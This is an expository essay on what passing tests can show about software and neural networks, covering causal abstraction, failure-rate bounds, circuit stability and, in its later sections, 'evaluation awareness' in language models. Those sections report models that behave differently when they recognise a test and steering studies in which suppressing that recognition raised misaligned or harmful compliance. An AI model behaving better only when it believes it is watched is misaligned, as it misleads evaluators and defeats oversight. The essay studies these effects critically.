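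To find out whether a trained network works this way, researchers look for an internal value that corresponds to the first comparison. They replace it with the value from a run where that comparison came out differently, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. In one network that had learned the task, they could not match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons, and found a match only when they let each variable correspond to a combination of neurons.

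### Billing and delivery addresses

The post uses abstract variables, but an imaginary online shop makes the example easier to follow. The shop's program is supposed to add a surcharge when it sends a parcel to an island. Let X₁ = 1 if the customer's *billing* address is on an island and 0 if it is on the mainland, and let X₂ be the same for the *delivery* address. By mistake, the program uses the billing address. It copies X₁ into an internal record, X₃, and adds the surcharge (X₅ = 1) if the record is 1:

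- X₃ = X₁
- X₅ = X₃

Another internal value, X₄, does not affect the surcharge. In every test order, the customer is buying for themselves, so the two addresses are the same and the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

An investigator proposes a simpler model with three variables:

- Y₂ = Y₁
- Y₃ = Y₂

She maps Y₁ to the delivery address, Y₂ to the internal record and Y₃ to the surcharge, so that

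τ(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = (x₂, x₃, x₅)

She therefore concludes that the delivery address determines the record, which determines the surcharge. She is wrong about the address, but she can't discover the mistake from her tests.

In one of these tests, both addresses are on the mainland, and the investigator sets the internal record to 1. The program then adds the surcharge, so X₂ = 0, X₃ = 1 and X₅ = 1, which τ translates as (0, 1, 1). In her simple model, Y₁ is 0, she sets Y₂ to 1, and the equation Y₃ = Y₂ gives 1. The result is again (0, 1, 1), so the two models agree.

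The table lists all six tests she can run on matching addresses by changing only the record, then two orders she never tested.

| Billing, delivery | Change to the record | Program (delivery, record, surcharge) | Explanation's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | Set to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | Set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
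| 1, 1 | Set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | Set to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **1, 0 (untested)** | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **0, 1 (untested)** | None | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the seventh row, a customer on an island sends a gift to the mainland. The explanation predicts no surcharge, but the program adds one.

The investigator has good evidence that the record controls the surcharge, because she changed the record by itself, but she has never done the same with the delivery address. When she switches from a mainland customer to an island customer, the billing address changes too, so the switch does not meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention on the delivery address. A proper intervention would produce an order whose billing and delivery addresses differ, which is outside her tested region.

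### Adding a condition

One commenter replied that the explanation should include the condition "x₁ = x₂". Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work for nearly all usual inputs but fail on inputs designed to defeat them. The commenter wanted to allow explanations of the usual cases, as long as they include the conditions under which they apply. This resembles Woodward's defence of Hooke's law, which also holds only within a range.

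The post's author answered that the condition would make the predictions correct, but that the explanation would still misdescribe how the model works, even on inputs that satisfy the condition. This seems right. A customer whose billing and delivery addresses are both on an island pays the surcharge. If the delivery address were the cause, she would not have paid it if she had sent the parcel to the mainland and kept the same billing address, but she would have. So the explanation correctly predicts the surcharge on an order that the investigator tested, but is wrong about its cause.

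Hooke's law correctly predicts how far a spring would stretch if someone changed the weight, as long as both the old and new weights are below the spring's limit. But any change that would show which of the two addresses matters also breaks the condition that they match.

The commenter could respond that an explanation with this condition doesn't cover orders with two different addresses. But then the explanation should not single out the delivery address. A footnote in the post allows readers to treat the two inputs as one, and the investigator's tests do show that when the addresses are the same, the address determines the surcharge. That is enough for an accountant who wants to forecast income from ordinary orders, but not for a programmer who has to correct the charge on gifts.

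### The next input

The investigator could add gifts to her tests, but some other difference might remain. In the discussion of the post, a commenter and the author both described a general way to construct such cases. Number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that the tests cover inputs 1 to n. For any model M, there is another model M⁺ that agrees with it on all of these and differs on the next:

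- M⁺(x) = M(x) for x from 1 to n
- M⁺(x) ≠ M(x) for x = n + 1

An explanation that predicts M's outputs on every test also predicts those of M⁺, but it must be wrong about at least one of the two models on input n + 1. The author did not find this surprising, and thought that people who study networks should work out which assumptions would exclude models like M⁺. The construction works whenever at least one possible input is untested, but it does not show that M⁺ is likely. Few shops would have a program that goes wrong at exactly order 3,001, but using the wrong address is an ordinary mistake.

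Several papers from 2026 prove limits of this kind under more specific assumptions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers an evaluator who sees only a model's replies to a finite set of tests and wants to know whether the model is "aligned", meaning roughly that it would behave as intended everywhere. If models can respond to features that distinguish tests from ordinary use, and if the range of possible models is wide enough, passing shows only that the model belongs to a class whose members all behave alike under those tests, some of which may behave differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro still thinks such tests are useful for finding failures and measuring how a model behaves under the conditions they cover.

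Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large an evaluator's error can be. One of his examples is a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing but belongs to someone who lives in a snowy place. Compare a good car with a bad one that behaves identically except in snow. Let ε be the share of test drives with snow, δ the share of the owner's drives with snow, and L the amount by which snow raises the bad car's failure rate. After m random test drives, any method of estimating the owner's failure rate will have an average error, for at least one of the two cars, of at least

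(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

The last factor is the chance that none of the test drives had snow. Suppose that one test drive in 10,000 has snow, the evaluator makes 1,000 drives, and the owner meets snow on 90 per cent of trips. The bad car always fails in snow and never fails otherwise. The chance of no snow in testing is about 90 per cent, so the average error is at least 0.9/4 × 0.905, or about 20 percentage points. The error is this large because the cars' true failure rates for the owner are 0 and 90 per cent, but the evaluator will probably get the same results for both.

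An evaluator who thought of snow would test the car in it, so the theorem matters more when nobody knows which condition is dangerous. Srivastava also considers an evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier results. Choosing this way does not help her if the dangerous inputs are scattered at random, because earlier results then give her no reason to try one input before another. But random scattering also makes dangerous inputs as rare in use as in testing, on average, so the theorem guarantees a far smaller error.

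Reading a program's code does not settle every question about what it will do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who can read the code and run it for as long as she likes, and who wants to clear only programs that never perform a forbidden action. If a program performs that action, a record of the run up to that moment proves the violation. But any system of machine-checkable proofs will either fail to clear some safe program or clear an unsafe one.

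One of his examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Mathematicians believe no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can yet certify that the program is safe.

The theorem assumes that programs can run forever with unlimited memory. If the rule covers only a program's first T steps, the gatekeeper can decide any case by running the program for T steps, but any checker that is always right must run for nearly that long on some programs. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the difficulty comes from specially constructed programs rather than typical ones. A network that turns an input of fixed length into a single score takes a fixed number of steps, so his main theorem does not rule out certifying it.

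Passing a test can also show that a model draws certain distinctions, but it cannot show that the model draws no others. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) assumes that a model's reply depends only on how it perceives the current input, with no memory of earlier ones. Under that assumption, a model that replies differently to two inputs must distinguish them, but a model that gives both the same reply may also distinguish them and not use the difference. The evaluator faces a similar limit, since a judge who cannot taste the difference between butter and margarine cannot find out by tasting whether a cook used the right one.

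### What a clean record shows

An evaluator can reach a stronger conclusion if she accepts a low failure rate instead of demanding no failures at all. Suppose that she draws orders at random from those the shop receives, and that the program fails on an unknown share p of them. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher rate would probably produce at least one failure, so if she sees none, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

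*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general rule that after n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n. The experimenter who tested 60 springs and concluded that fewer than one in 20 would fail relied on the same arithmetic. To show with the same confidence that a failure rate is no higher than one in a billion, an evaluator would need about three billion tests with no failures.

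A clean record does not exclude M⁺, which might fail on input 3,001. It limits only how often such inputs turn up.

However, the tests must be independent. If someone makes 3,000 prompts by putting different names into 15 sentence templates, and a model's success depends only on the template, she has really run only 15 tests. Even if the templates are a random sample of the sentences she cares about, 15 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 18 per cent. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) mentions the further difficulty that developers may already have adjusted a system to pass the test. An evaluator who finds a failure and corrects the program has to start counting again, because the earlier successes belong to a different program.

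Engineers face these questions when a failure could be disastrous. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of at most one failure per 10,000 times it was needed. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), 99 per cent confidence in that target would take between 10,000 and 100,000 tests if the tests are assumed to be independent, as is usual. The formula above gives about 46,000. The paper gives a way to check how far doubts about independence should reduce the engineers' confidence.

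### When use differs from testing

The limit of 0.1 per cent applies to orders like those in the tests. Suppose that 1 per cent of the shop's orders were gifts during testing, but that half of them are gifts at Christmas. Any particular kind of gift order is then 50 times as likely as before, and other orders are less likely. If q(x) is the probability of order x in testing and u(x) is its probability in use, then u(x) is never more than 50q(x), so

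failure rate in use = sum of u(x) over failing orders ≤ 50 × sum of q(x) over failing orders

The sum on the right is the failure rate in testing. If it is at most 0.1 per cent, the failure rate in use is at most 5 per cent.

This is the best limit she can get from the 0.1 per cent figure alone. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent in testing could mean that the program fails on one gift in ten and on nothing else. At Christmas, when half the orders are gifts, it would then fail on 5 per cent of them.

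Engineers can reweight test results by class of input, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes, much as a planner can reweight the effect of advice by type of family. Reweighting corrects the estimated failure rate if some tests failed. If none failed, the estimate stays at zero and only the upper limit changes. To certify a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent at Christmas, the evaluator could run 150,000 tests with the old mix of orders, or 3,000 with the Christmas mix if she knows that mix in advance.

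If testing could never have included a gift, no number of passed tests puts an upper bound on the failure rate for gifts. The program with the wrong address could pass 3,000 tests, or three billion, and still charge the wrong amount on every gift between an island and the mainland. A certificate like Asiaee's has the same limitation.

The evaluator may still be able to put an upper limit on the failure rate in use if she knows how common the missing inputs are. Suppose that 2 per cent of the orders in use are ones that testing could not have drawn, and that none of the others is more than 50 times as likely in use as in testing. At worst the program fails on all of the missing orders, which adds 2 percentage points to the limit of 5 per cent for failures on the other orders, so its failure rate in use is at most 7 per cent.

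### Covering a whole region

The shop's program has only four possible combinations of addresses, so an evaluator can test them all. She then knows that the surcharge depends on the billing address and not on the delivery address. Any other program that gives the same results on those four tests will also match it on every possible input. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no input, reaching about 1.1 trillion with 40 inputs.

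A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The simplest method is to calculate with ranges instead of single values. Suppose two inputs, a and b, can each be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and part of a network computes 2a − b. The smallest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. If the network answers "yes" whenever this result is above 0.1, it answers "yes" for every pair of inputs in these ranges.

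The method can fail to prove something true. If another part of the network computes a − a, the result is always 0, but a calculation using only the ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The evaluator can get tighter results by dividing the region into smaller pieces and calculating the ranges for each, but this takes longer, and may take far too long for a large network and a wide region.

Proofs can also reduce the number of random tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers an evaluator who has proved that a program works on all but a small share w of the inputs it receives in use. If p is the failure rate on those remaining inputs, the overall failure rate is wp. If w is one in a million and she wants an overall rate of at most one in a billion, she only needs to show that p is at most one in a thousand. That takes about 3,000 successful tests on inputs from the unproved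 part, compared with three billion by testing alone. However, she must know exactly how often each kind of input occurs in use, or she cannot calculate w.

Such a proof establishes what a program does within the region, but not necessarily how. In the task with two pairs of items, for example, there are only 16 possible inputs if each item is either 0 or 1. The algorithm that compares the pairs gives the right answer on all of them, and so does an algorithm that counts the 1s and answers "yes" if the total is even. The input (1, 1, 0, 1) has one matching pair and three 1s, so both algorithms answer "no". Even after trying every input, nobody can tell from the answers which of the two algorithms a network uses.

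Looking inside the network may help, but more than one explanation can remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. More than one circuit reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the tests for causal abstraction, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

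How many algorithms pass depends on which mappings the investigator allows. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that calculates the answer to the pairs task directly from all four items. It also compares the first pair but doesn't use the result. With a complicated enough mapping, this circuit still counts as carrying out the algorithm that compares the pairs. But to "set" the result of the first comparison, an experimenter has to replace the rule the circuit uses to calculate its answer.

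*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) considers the extreme case, where the mapping is unrestricted. Under certain assumptions, *any* algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of *any* network that performs it. The assumptions include that the network is large enough and that every layer preserves all the information about the input. In practice, the mappings are often extremely hard to find.

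One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as those that add and subtract the activity of neurons. This rules out many artificial matches, but it still allows the mistake about the two addresses, because that mapping takes three of the program's values unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a complicated mapping can show that a network implements an algorithm, since an experimenter can use the mapping to control the network, but they deny that every such claim of implementation is a good explanation. They find it hard to see what more someone could ask for if she wants to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time. But people usually also want to know what the network will do with inputs they have not observed, or after further training.

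The two algorithms for the pairs task agree as long as each item has one of two forms. Suppose the faces can now be happy (0), sad (1) or angry (2). Two identical shapes followed by a sad face and an angry one make one matching pair and one pair that doesn't match, so the right answer is "no". Both algorithms give this answer, since the one that counts 1s finds either one or three of them, depending on the shapes. But if the second pair is a happy face and an angry one, the algorithm that compares the pairs still answers "no", while the one that counts 1s answers "yes" because the number of 1s is even. A proof that covered all 16 of the original inputs would not have shown which answer to expect.

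## Predicting a language model's behaviour outside the tested prompts

An evaluator who knew that a network compares the two pairs, instead of counting the 1s, could predict its answer to a happy face and an angry one before testing it on any angry faces. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made this kind of prediction about a language model in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found internal variables that cause the model's answers to one set of prompts, and used them to predict whether its answers to different prompts would be right.

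### Copying a value into familiar prompts

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with about eight billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. One task was a version of the name task studied in GPT-2 Small, with an instruction to output the name that occurs only once. Earlier research proposed an algorithm in which the model records whether the answer is the first or second name, then looks up the name in that position.

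To find this record, Huang and colleagues took prompts that the model answers correctly and searched for a combination of internal values that encodes the position. They adjusted the combination until swapping its value between two prompts changed the answer as the algorithm predicts. They could then apply their method, *counterfactual simulation*, to a new kind of prompt, such as one with Chinese names. Suppose the prompt names Li Bai and Du Fu, and the model answers "Li Bai", the first name.

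1. Run the new prompt and save the value of the position record.
2. Copy this value into the model while it processes a familiar prompt, such as one about Anna and Paul.
3. Check whether the model now outputs the first name, "Anna", whatever it would have answered otherwise.
4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the first name.

If 19 runs out of 20 give the first name, the score is 0.95 and "Li Bai" is probably right. If only 11 do, the model seems to have reached "Li Bai" in some other way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. The investigator doesn't need to know the right answer to the new prompt or have a collection of the model's past mistakes.

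A second method, *value probing*, uses the same record but needs no extra runs. The investigator trains a simple classifier on familiar prompts to sort the record's values into "first" and "second". For a new prompt, the classifier gives a probability to each label, and the larger probability is the score. A value that falls between the two groups gets a low score.

### Familiar prompts and changed ones

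The other four tasks were to judge whether a price lies between two others, to name the country a city is in, to answer multiple-choice exam questions, and to obey an instruction not to show any knowledge of Harry Potter. For each task, Huang and colleagues chose two changes to the prompts that left the task the same but made the model less accurate. On the name task, for example, accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 83 per cent with Chinese names, and to 71 per cent with a reworded prompt.

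They compared their methods with two common ones. The first uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives its own answer. The second uses a *probe*, a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal values, whether or not those values affect the answer.

Each score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. Each cell gives the score on familiar prompts, then on changed ones. The confidence column uses the best of four versions in each case. The probe reads the end of the prompt.

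| Task | Change to the prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name that occurs once | Chinese names | 0.999, then 0.997 | 0.935, then 0.767 | 0.822, then 0.607 |
| Price between two others | Different currency | 0.907, then 0.856 | 0.804, then 0.631 | 0.955, then 0.627 |
| Country of a city | Worked examples all from one country | 0.908, then 0.931 | 0.836, then 0.739 | 0.895, then 0.858 |
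| Exam questions | Misleading extra option | 0.785, then 0.810 | 0.810, then 0.770 | 0.804, then 0.694 |
| No Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.919, then 0.772 | 0.682, then 0.739 | 0.940, then 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. On the price task, however, the probe did better on familiar prompts, so an investigator who had tested only those prompts would have chosen it. Changing the currency symbol reduced the probe's score from 0.955 to 0.627.

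A further experiment made the city prompts gradually harder. Each prompt began with two worked examples from the same country. The model got 89 per cent of its answers right when the examples were from Vietnam and 72 per cent when they were from Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 for Vietnam to 0.739 for Suriname, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

Value probing was less reliable. It scored 0.804 on the familiar name prompts and 0.611 on those with Chinese names. On the city task, it scored 0.603 even before the prompts changed.

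### Why the prediction carries over

Huang and colleagues assume that a model which consistently gets a task right uses a systematic method, and that it uses the same method when it gets unfamiliar prompts right. On this assumption, a model that didn't use the method on a new prompt would be right only by luck. The assumption is plausible for finding names, but less so for a task that a model can do in several unrelated ways.

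The method must also remain correct for the new prompts. Huang and colleagues ensured this by changing only details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency. If a new prompt asked for the name that occurs *twice*, the model might keep using its old method and get a high score for a wrong answer.

Even when both assumptions hold, the investigator still has to choose the right variable. Some values in the early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not a later step goes wrong.

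Counterfactual simulation had the smallest advantage where the researchers knew least about how the model works. For the exam questions, they knew that the model tracks the position of the chosen option, but not how it solves problems in algebra or international law. On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence, and with the misleading option it did only slightly better. For the reworded Harry Potter request, it beat confidence by less than the variation between repeated runs.

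Each prediction also requires the new prompt, because the investigator has to run it and save a value, just as the planner combined a trial's results with a survey of who controlled the food in the second place. A company could use the method after release to decide which answers a person should check. A regulator who wants to know before release how many answers will be wrong would still need a sample of the prompts users will write. The scores in the table don't give an error rate, because every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

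### Does a circuit survive a change of wording?

Several later studies tested whether a model uses the same components when the wording changes. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in numerals and in words. The median model got 87 per cent right in numerals, 36 per cent in English words, 18 per cent in Spanish and 7 per cent in Italian.

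In each model, de Varda and colleagues used a fast approximation to activation patching to find the 1 per cent of units that mattered most for sums in numerals. Sums written in English shared more of these units than sums in Spanish or Italian. Models with more overlap tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish. The correlation of 0.47 in Italian could have been due to chance.

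When a model hardly used its numeral circuit on an individual sum written in words, its answer was almost always wrong. Answers were more likely to be right when the model did use the circuit, but they were still often wrong. The circuit is like a support factor, necessary for success but not enough to guarantee it, so an investigator can predict failure more confidently than success.

Researchers also disagree about whether one circuit handles a task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 Small chooses between singular and plural verbs. Their sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. They found similar differences on the name task. In one case, they patched in a circuit from another sentence to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured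 singular ones. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase a task in endless ways.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on the same point of grammar. Its circuit controlled the choice of verb across several templates and in natural sentences, and it worked for 36 pairs of verbs that were not used to find it. But it worked poorly when an adverb came just before the verb, and values from the simplest template did not transfer to the other templates, although values from the others did transfer to the simplest.

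These results may be compatible because the tests were different. Wu and colleagues compared the connections that mattered most for each template, while the other study tested whether values from one template could control the answer in another. A model with redundant circuits could pass the second test even if the connections that mattered most differed between templates.

The size of the change to the prompt also matters. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models rated sentences on a scale. In one case, the circuits found before and after the instruction was reworded shared 75 per cent of their connections, compared with 65 to 70 per cent for two halves of the same data and under 5 per cent for random circuits. When the prompt's field labels changed as well, the overlap was as low as 39 per cent. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee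 that a circuit will stay the same after a limited number of changes to the examples used to find it, but this doesn't extend to a new kind of prompt.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives a reason why it matters whether a model's circuit stays the same across inputs. A model that learns a separate algorithm for each input length must fail beyond some length, because it can hold only a limited number of algorithms. Using one algorithm for every length avoids this problem.

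Investigators may sometimes be able to predict such failures without looking inside the model. De Varda and colleagues found that one model's uncertainty about the next word explained 20 per cent of the variation in correctness in Spanish, while use of the numeral circuit explained 5 per cent. In English the two explained about the same amount. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes a harder test, in which an AI system had to judge whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Systems that could use a tool for reading the model's internal activity did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

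Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* that they could observe a small model's attention patterns, without altering them, and predict how it would treat unfamiliar strings of brackets. Causal knowledge seems to help prediction most when researchers know the algorithm well, as they did for the name task.

### When the test itself is a cause

All these studies changed the content or wording of a task. Whether a task is part of a test can also affect what a model does. Some models write in their reasoning that the user may be testing them. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness* and measure it by what the model writes or by patterns in its internal activity, so the term need not imply consciousness.

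Researchers use *steering* to find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Steering means adding a pattern to the model's internal values, or subtracting one, while it produces an answer. Researchers look for a pattern that differs between test-like and ordinary situations, subtract it, and check whether the model behaves differently.

Developers publish some of these experiments in system cards, reports that accompany a new model, such as Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* from 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mention tests less often. The steering sometimes increased its rate of misaligned responses, roughly those that go against its developer's intentions. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a post on LessWrong, reports second-hand that the rate rose from 0 per cent before steering to 8 per cent after.

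An intervention on a model can change some behaviours more than others. The online summary *Evaluation Awareness* describes experiments on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. When researchers suppressed patterns linked to recognising tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and pretending to share the developer's aims, the model cooperated more with harmful instructions and with people who wanted to misuse it. Its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

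### What steering changes

If steering changed only whether the model recognised a test, the difference in behaviour would measure the effect of recognition. Woodward's third condition is that an intervention must affect the outcome, if at all, only through the supposed cause. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that a similar intervention does not meet this condition.

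Researchers looked for neurons in open models that were unusually active or inactive when the model wrote about being in a test. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their average values from other parts of the reasoning. Across several models and sets of prompts, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 13–52 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

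In QwQ-32B, one of the models, the intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests. Refusals fell even among responses that would not have mentioned a test anyway, and written mentions of tests explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the decrease. Many of the neurons also contributed directly to refusing. When Feng and colleagues preserved this contribution and suppressed the rest, about half of the lost refusals came back, while these mentions stayed rare.

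So at least half of the effect seems not to have depended on recognition, just as a hot weight would stretch a spring partly by warming it. Some of the rest may come from recognition that the model does not put into words. Feng and colleagues found that the intervention also weakened an internal signal of this unspoken recognition, although the signal is an imperfect measure.

If the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are right, its behaviour in those tests depended on something that the steering changed. But they do not show that it would misbehave 8 per cent of the time in ordinary use, because steering can change more than the model's recognition that it is being tested, and may leave some of that recognition in place.

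Other experiments raise further doubts about what steering changes. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering one model with patterns linked to flattery increased how often it recognised tests by about as much as steering it with patterns linked to scheming. A small effect may also result only from how the behaviour was measured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered four open models on 1,000 prompts, but the average score for the behaviour was already close to zero before steering, so it could hardly fall.

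### A test of what?

A model's behaviour when it recognises a test can depend on what kind of test it describes. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave 55 harmful requests to the open model Qwen3-32B and collected 500 responses to each. They chose requests that made the model mention tests unusually often. The model complied 57 per cent of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and 25 per cent of the time when it wrote that the user was testing whether it would refuse.

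Steering changed how often each idea appeared. If an evaluator reports only that she halved mentions of tests, she might have removed mostly one kind of mention or mostly the other, and the two removals would affect refusal differently.

To see whether the idea of being tested affects a model's response, Zhuang and Aranguri took responses that did not mention a test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a sentence about a test, and let the model continue. Ten of the 11 sentences they tried changed compliance in the direction they expected. In their main comparison, compliance differed by 22 percentage points between sentences about testing refusal and sentences about testing ability. But the paper's results section reports higher compliance with sentences about testing refusal, while its discussion reports the opposite. The experiment is good evidence that the inserted sentence affects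 compliance, but it does not settle which kind makes the model more cautious.

They also cut the reasoning off just before a sentence about a test. In 66 per cent of the continuations, the model soon wrote something similar. This is another case where removing a cause brings in a substitute, so the sentence might matter even if cutting it made little difference to the answer.

### More tests of the same kind

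Suppose that a model gives harmful help in 1 per cent of conversations when it recognises a test and in 9 per cent when it does not. If it recognises every test, 1,000 tests will put the rate at about 1 per cent, with a margin of 0.6 points either way. A hundred times as many tests will shrink the margin to 0.06 points. But if the model takes only 5 per cent of ordinary conversations for tests, its rate in use is

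0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 9% = 8.6%

The extra tests make the evaluator more certain of a number that doesn't apply to ordinary use, because they never vary the factor she needs to know about. The shop's test orders had the same flaw, since the two addresses always matched.

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from 2025. It declined to give full results from a set of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and false accusations, in a passage of the system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The model had often written that it was in a test, and the set consisted of "many similar variants of three core scenarios". Even many more variants would probably have given the model the same clues that it was being tested.

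An evaluator can learn more by presenting the same request in different settings, some of them close to ordinary use. If the model refuses in one setting and complies in another, the setting affects whether it refuses, whatever the reason. The request should stay the same because a more alarming one may make the model more likely both to recognise a test and to refuse. In Zhuang and Aranguri's data, the model refused 80 per cent of the time when it wrote only about a test of its refusals, and 35 per cent of the time when it did not mention a test. When each request counts equally, these figures become 74 and 39 per cent. The gap shrinks from 45 points to 35, so some of the original gap came from differences between the requests.

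*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes an experiment in which a change of setting revealed a difference that repeating the standard tests would not have shown. Researchers compared two kinds of simulated walking robot. One kind had controllers that had learned to respond to sensors, while the other followed a fixed rhythm and ignored its sensors. The two did about equally well on the standard tests, but when the researchers added noise to the sensors, the first kind got much worse and the second kept walking.

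Testing in varied settings has limits too, since no test reproduces everything about real use. An evaluator can also both vary the setting and steer the model internally. These methods have different weaknesses, so if both indicate the same effect, the evidence is stronger than from either alone.

### What evaluators say their results cover

In its decision about Haiku 4.5, Anthropic claimed less than the raw scores might suggest, writing that it did not trust the tests to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind. Anthropic made a broader claim in the abstract of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where it said that safety evaluations showed the model to be "a well-aligned model", with a rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as its predecessor's.

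The evidence for such a statement is a low rate in the scenarios that Anthropic used. If the statement is meant to cover the model's behaviour everywhere, it is a transport claim, and supporting it requires some reason to think that, among other things, whether the model recognises a test makes little difference to how it behaves.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can mislead if the two recognise tests at different rates, even though any flaw in the tests affects both. Suppose both give harmful help in 1 per cent of conversations they take for tests and 9 per cent of others. If the old model recognises half the tests and the new one recognises 90 per cent, their measured rates are 5 per cent and 1.8 per cent. The new model looks nearly three times as safe, although its behaviour in ordinary use may not have improved. This is a realistic worry, because both Hua and Feng and colleagues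 report that some models mentioned tests more often after later stages of training.

According to the online summary, Claude Mythos Preview with steering still had lower rates of misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without steering. Steering made Mythos Preview behave worse in some ways, so this more cautious comparison is better evidence that Mythos Preview was the safest of the three in those scenarios.

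The same summary reports that internal signs of recognition appeared in about 29 per cent of the test scenarios, and suggests behaviour in the other 71 per cent is a more reliable guide. This inference is reasonable if the measure misses few cases of recognition and the two groups of scenarios are otherwise alike. If the model failed to recognise mainly the mildest scenarios, its good behaviour in them would be weak evidence of how it behaves in the rest.

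Academic papers vary in the same way. Zhuang and Aranguri describe their findings as specific to Qwen3-32B, though they saw similar trends when they repeated the inserted-sentence experiment on a second model. Huang and colleagues say in their title that internal causes "robustly predict" behaviour outside the original distribution. Their evidence is about whether answers are correct, mostly in one model, after ten changes that left each task the same. It does not cover whether a model will behave differently outside a test.

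Pessimistic claims can also go too far. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to steer, but their main evidence that circuits depend on the template comes from two small models and three simple tasks.
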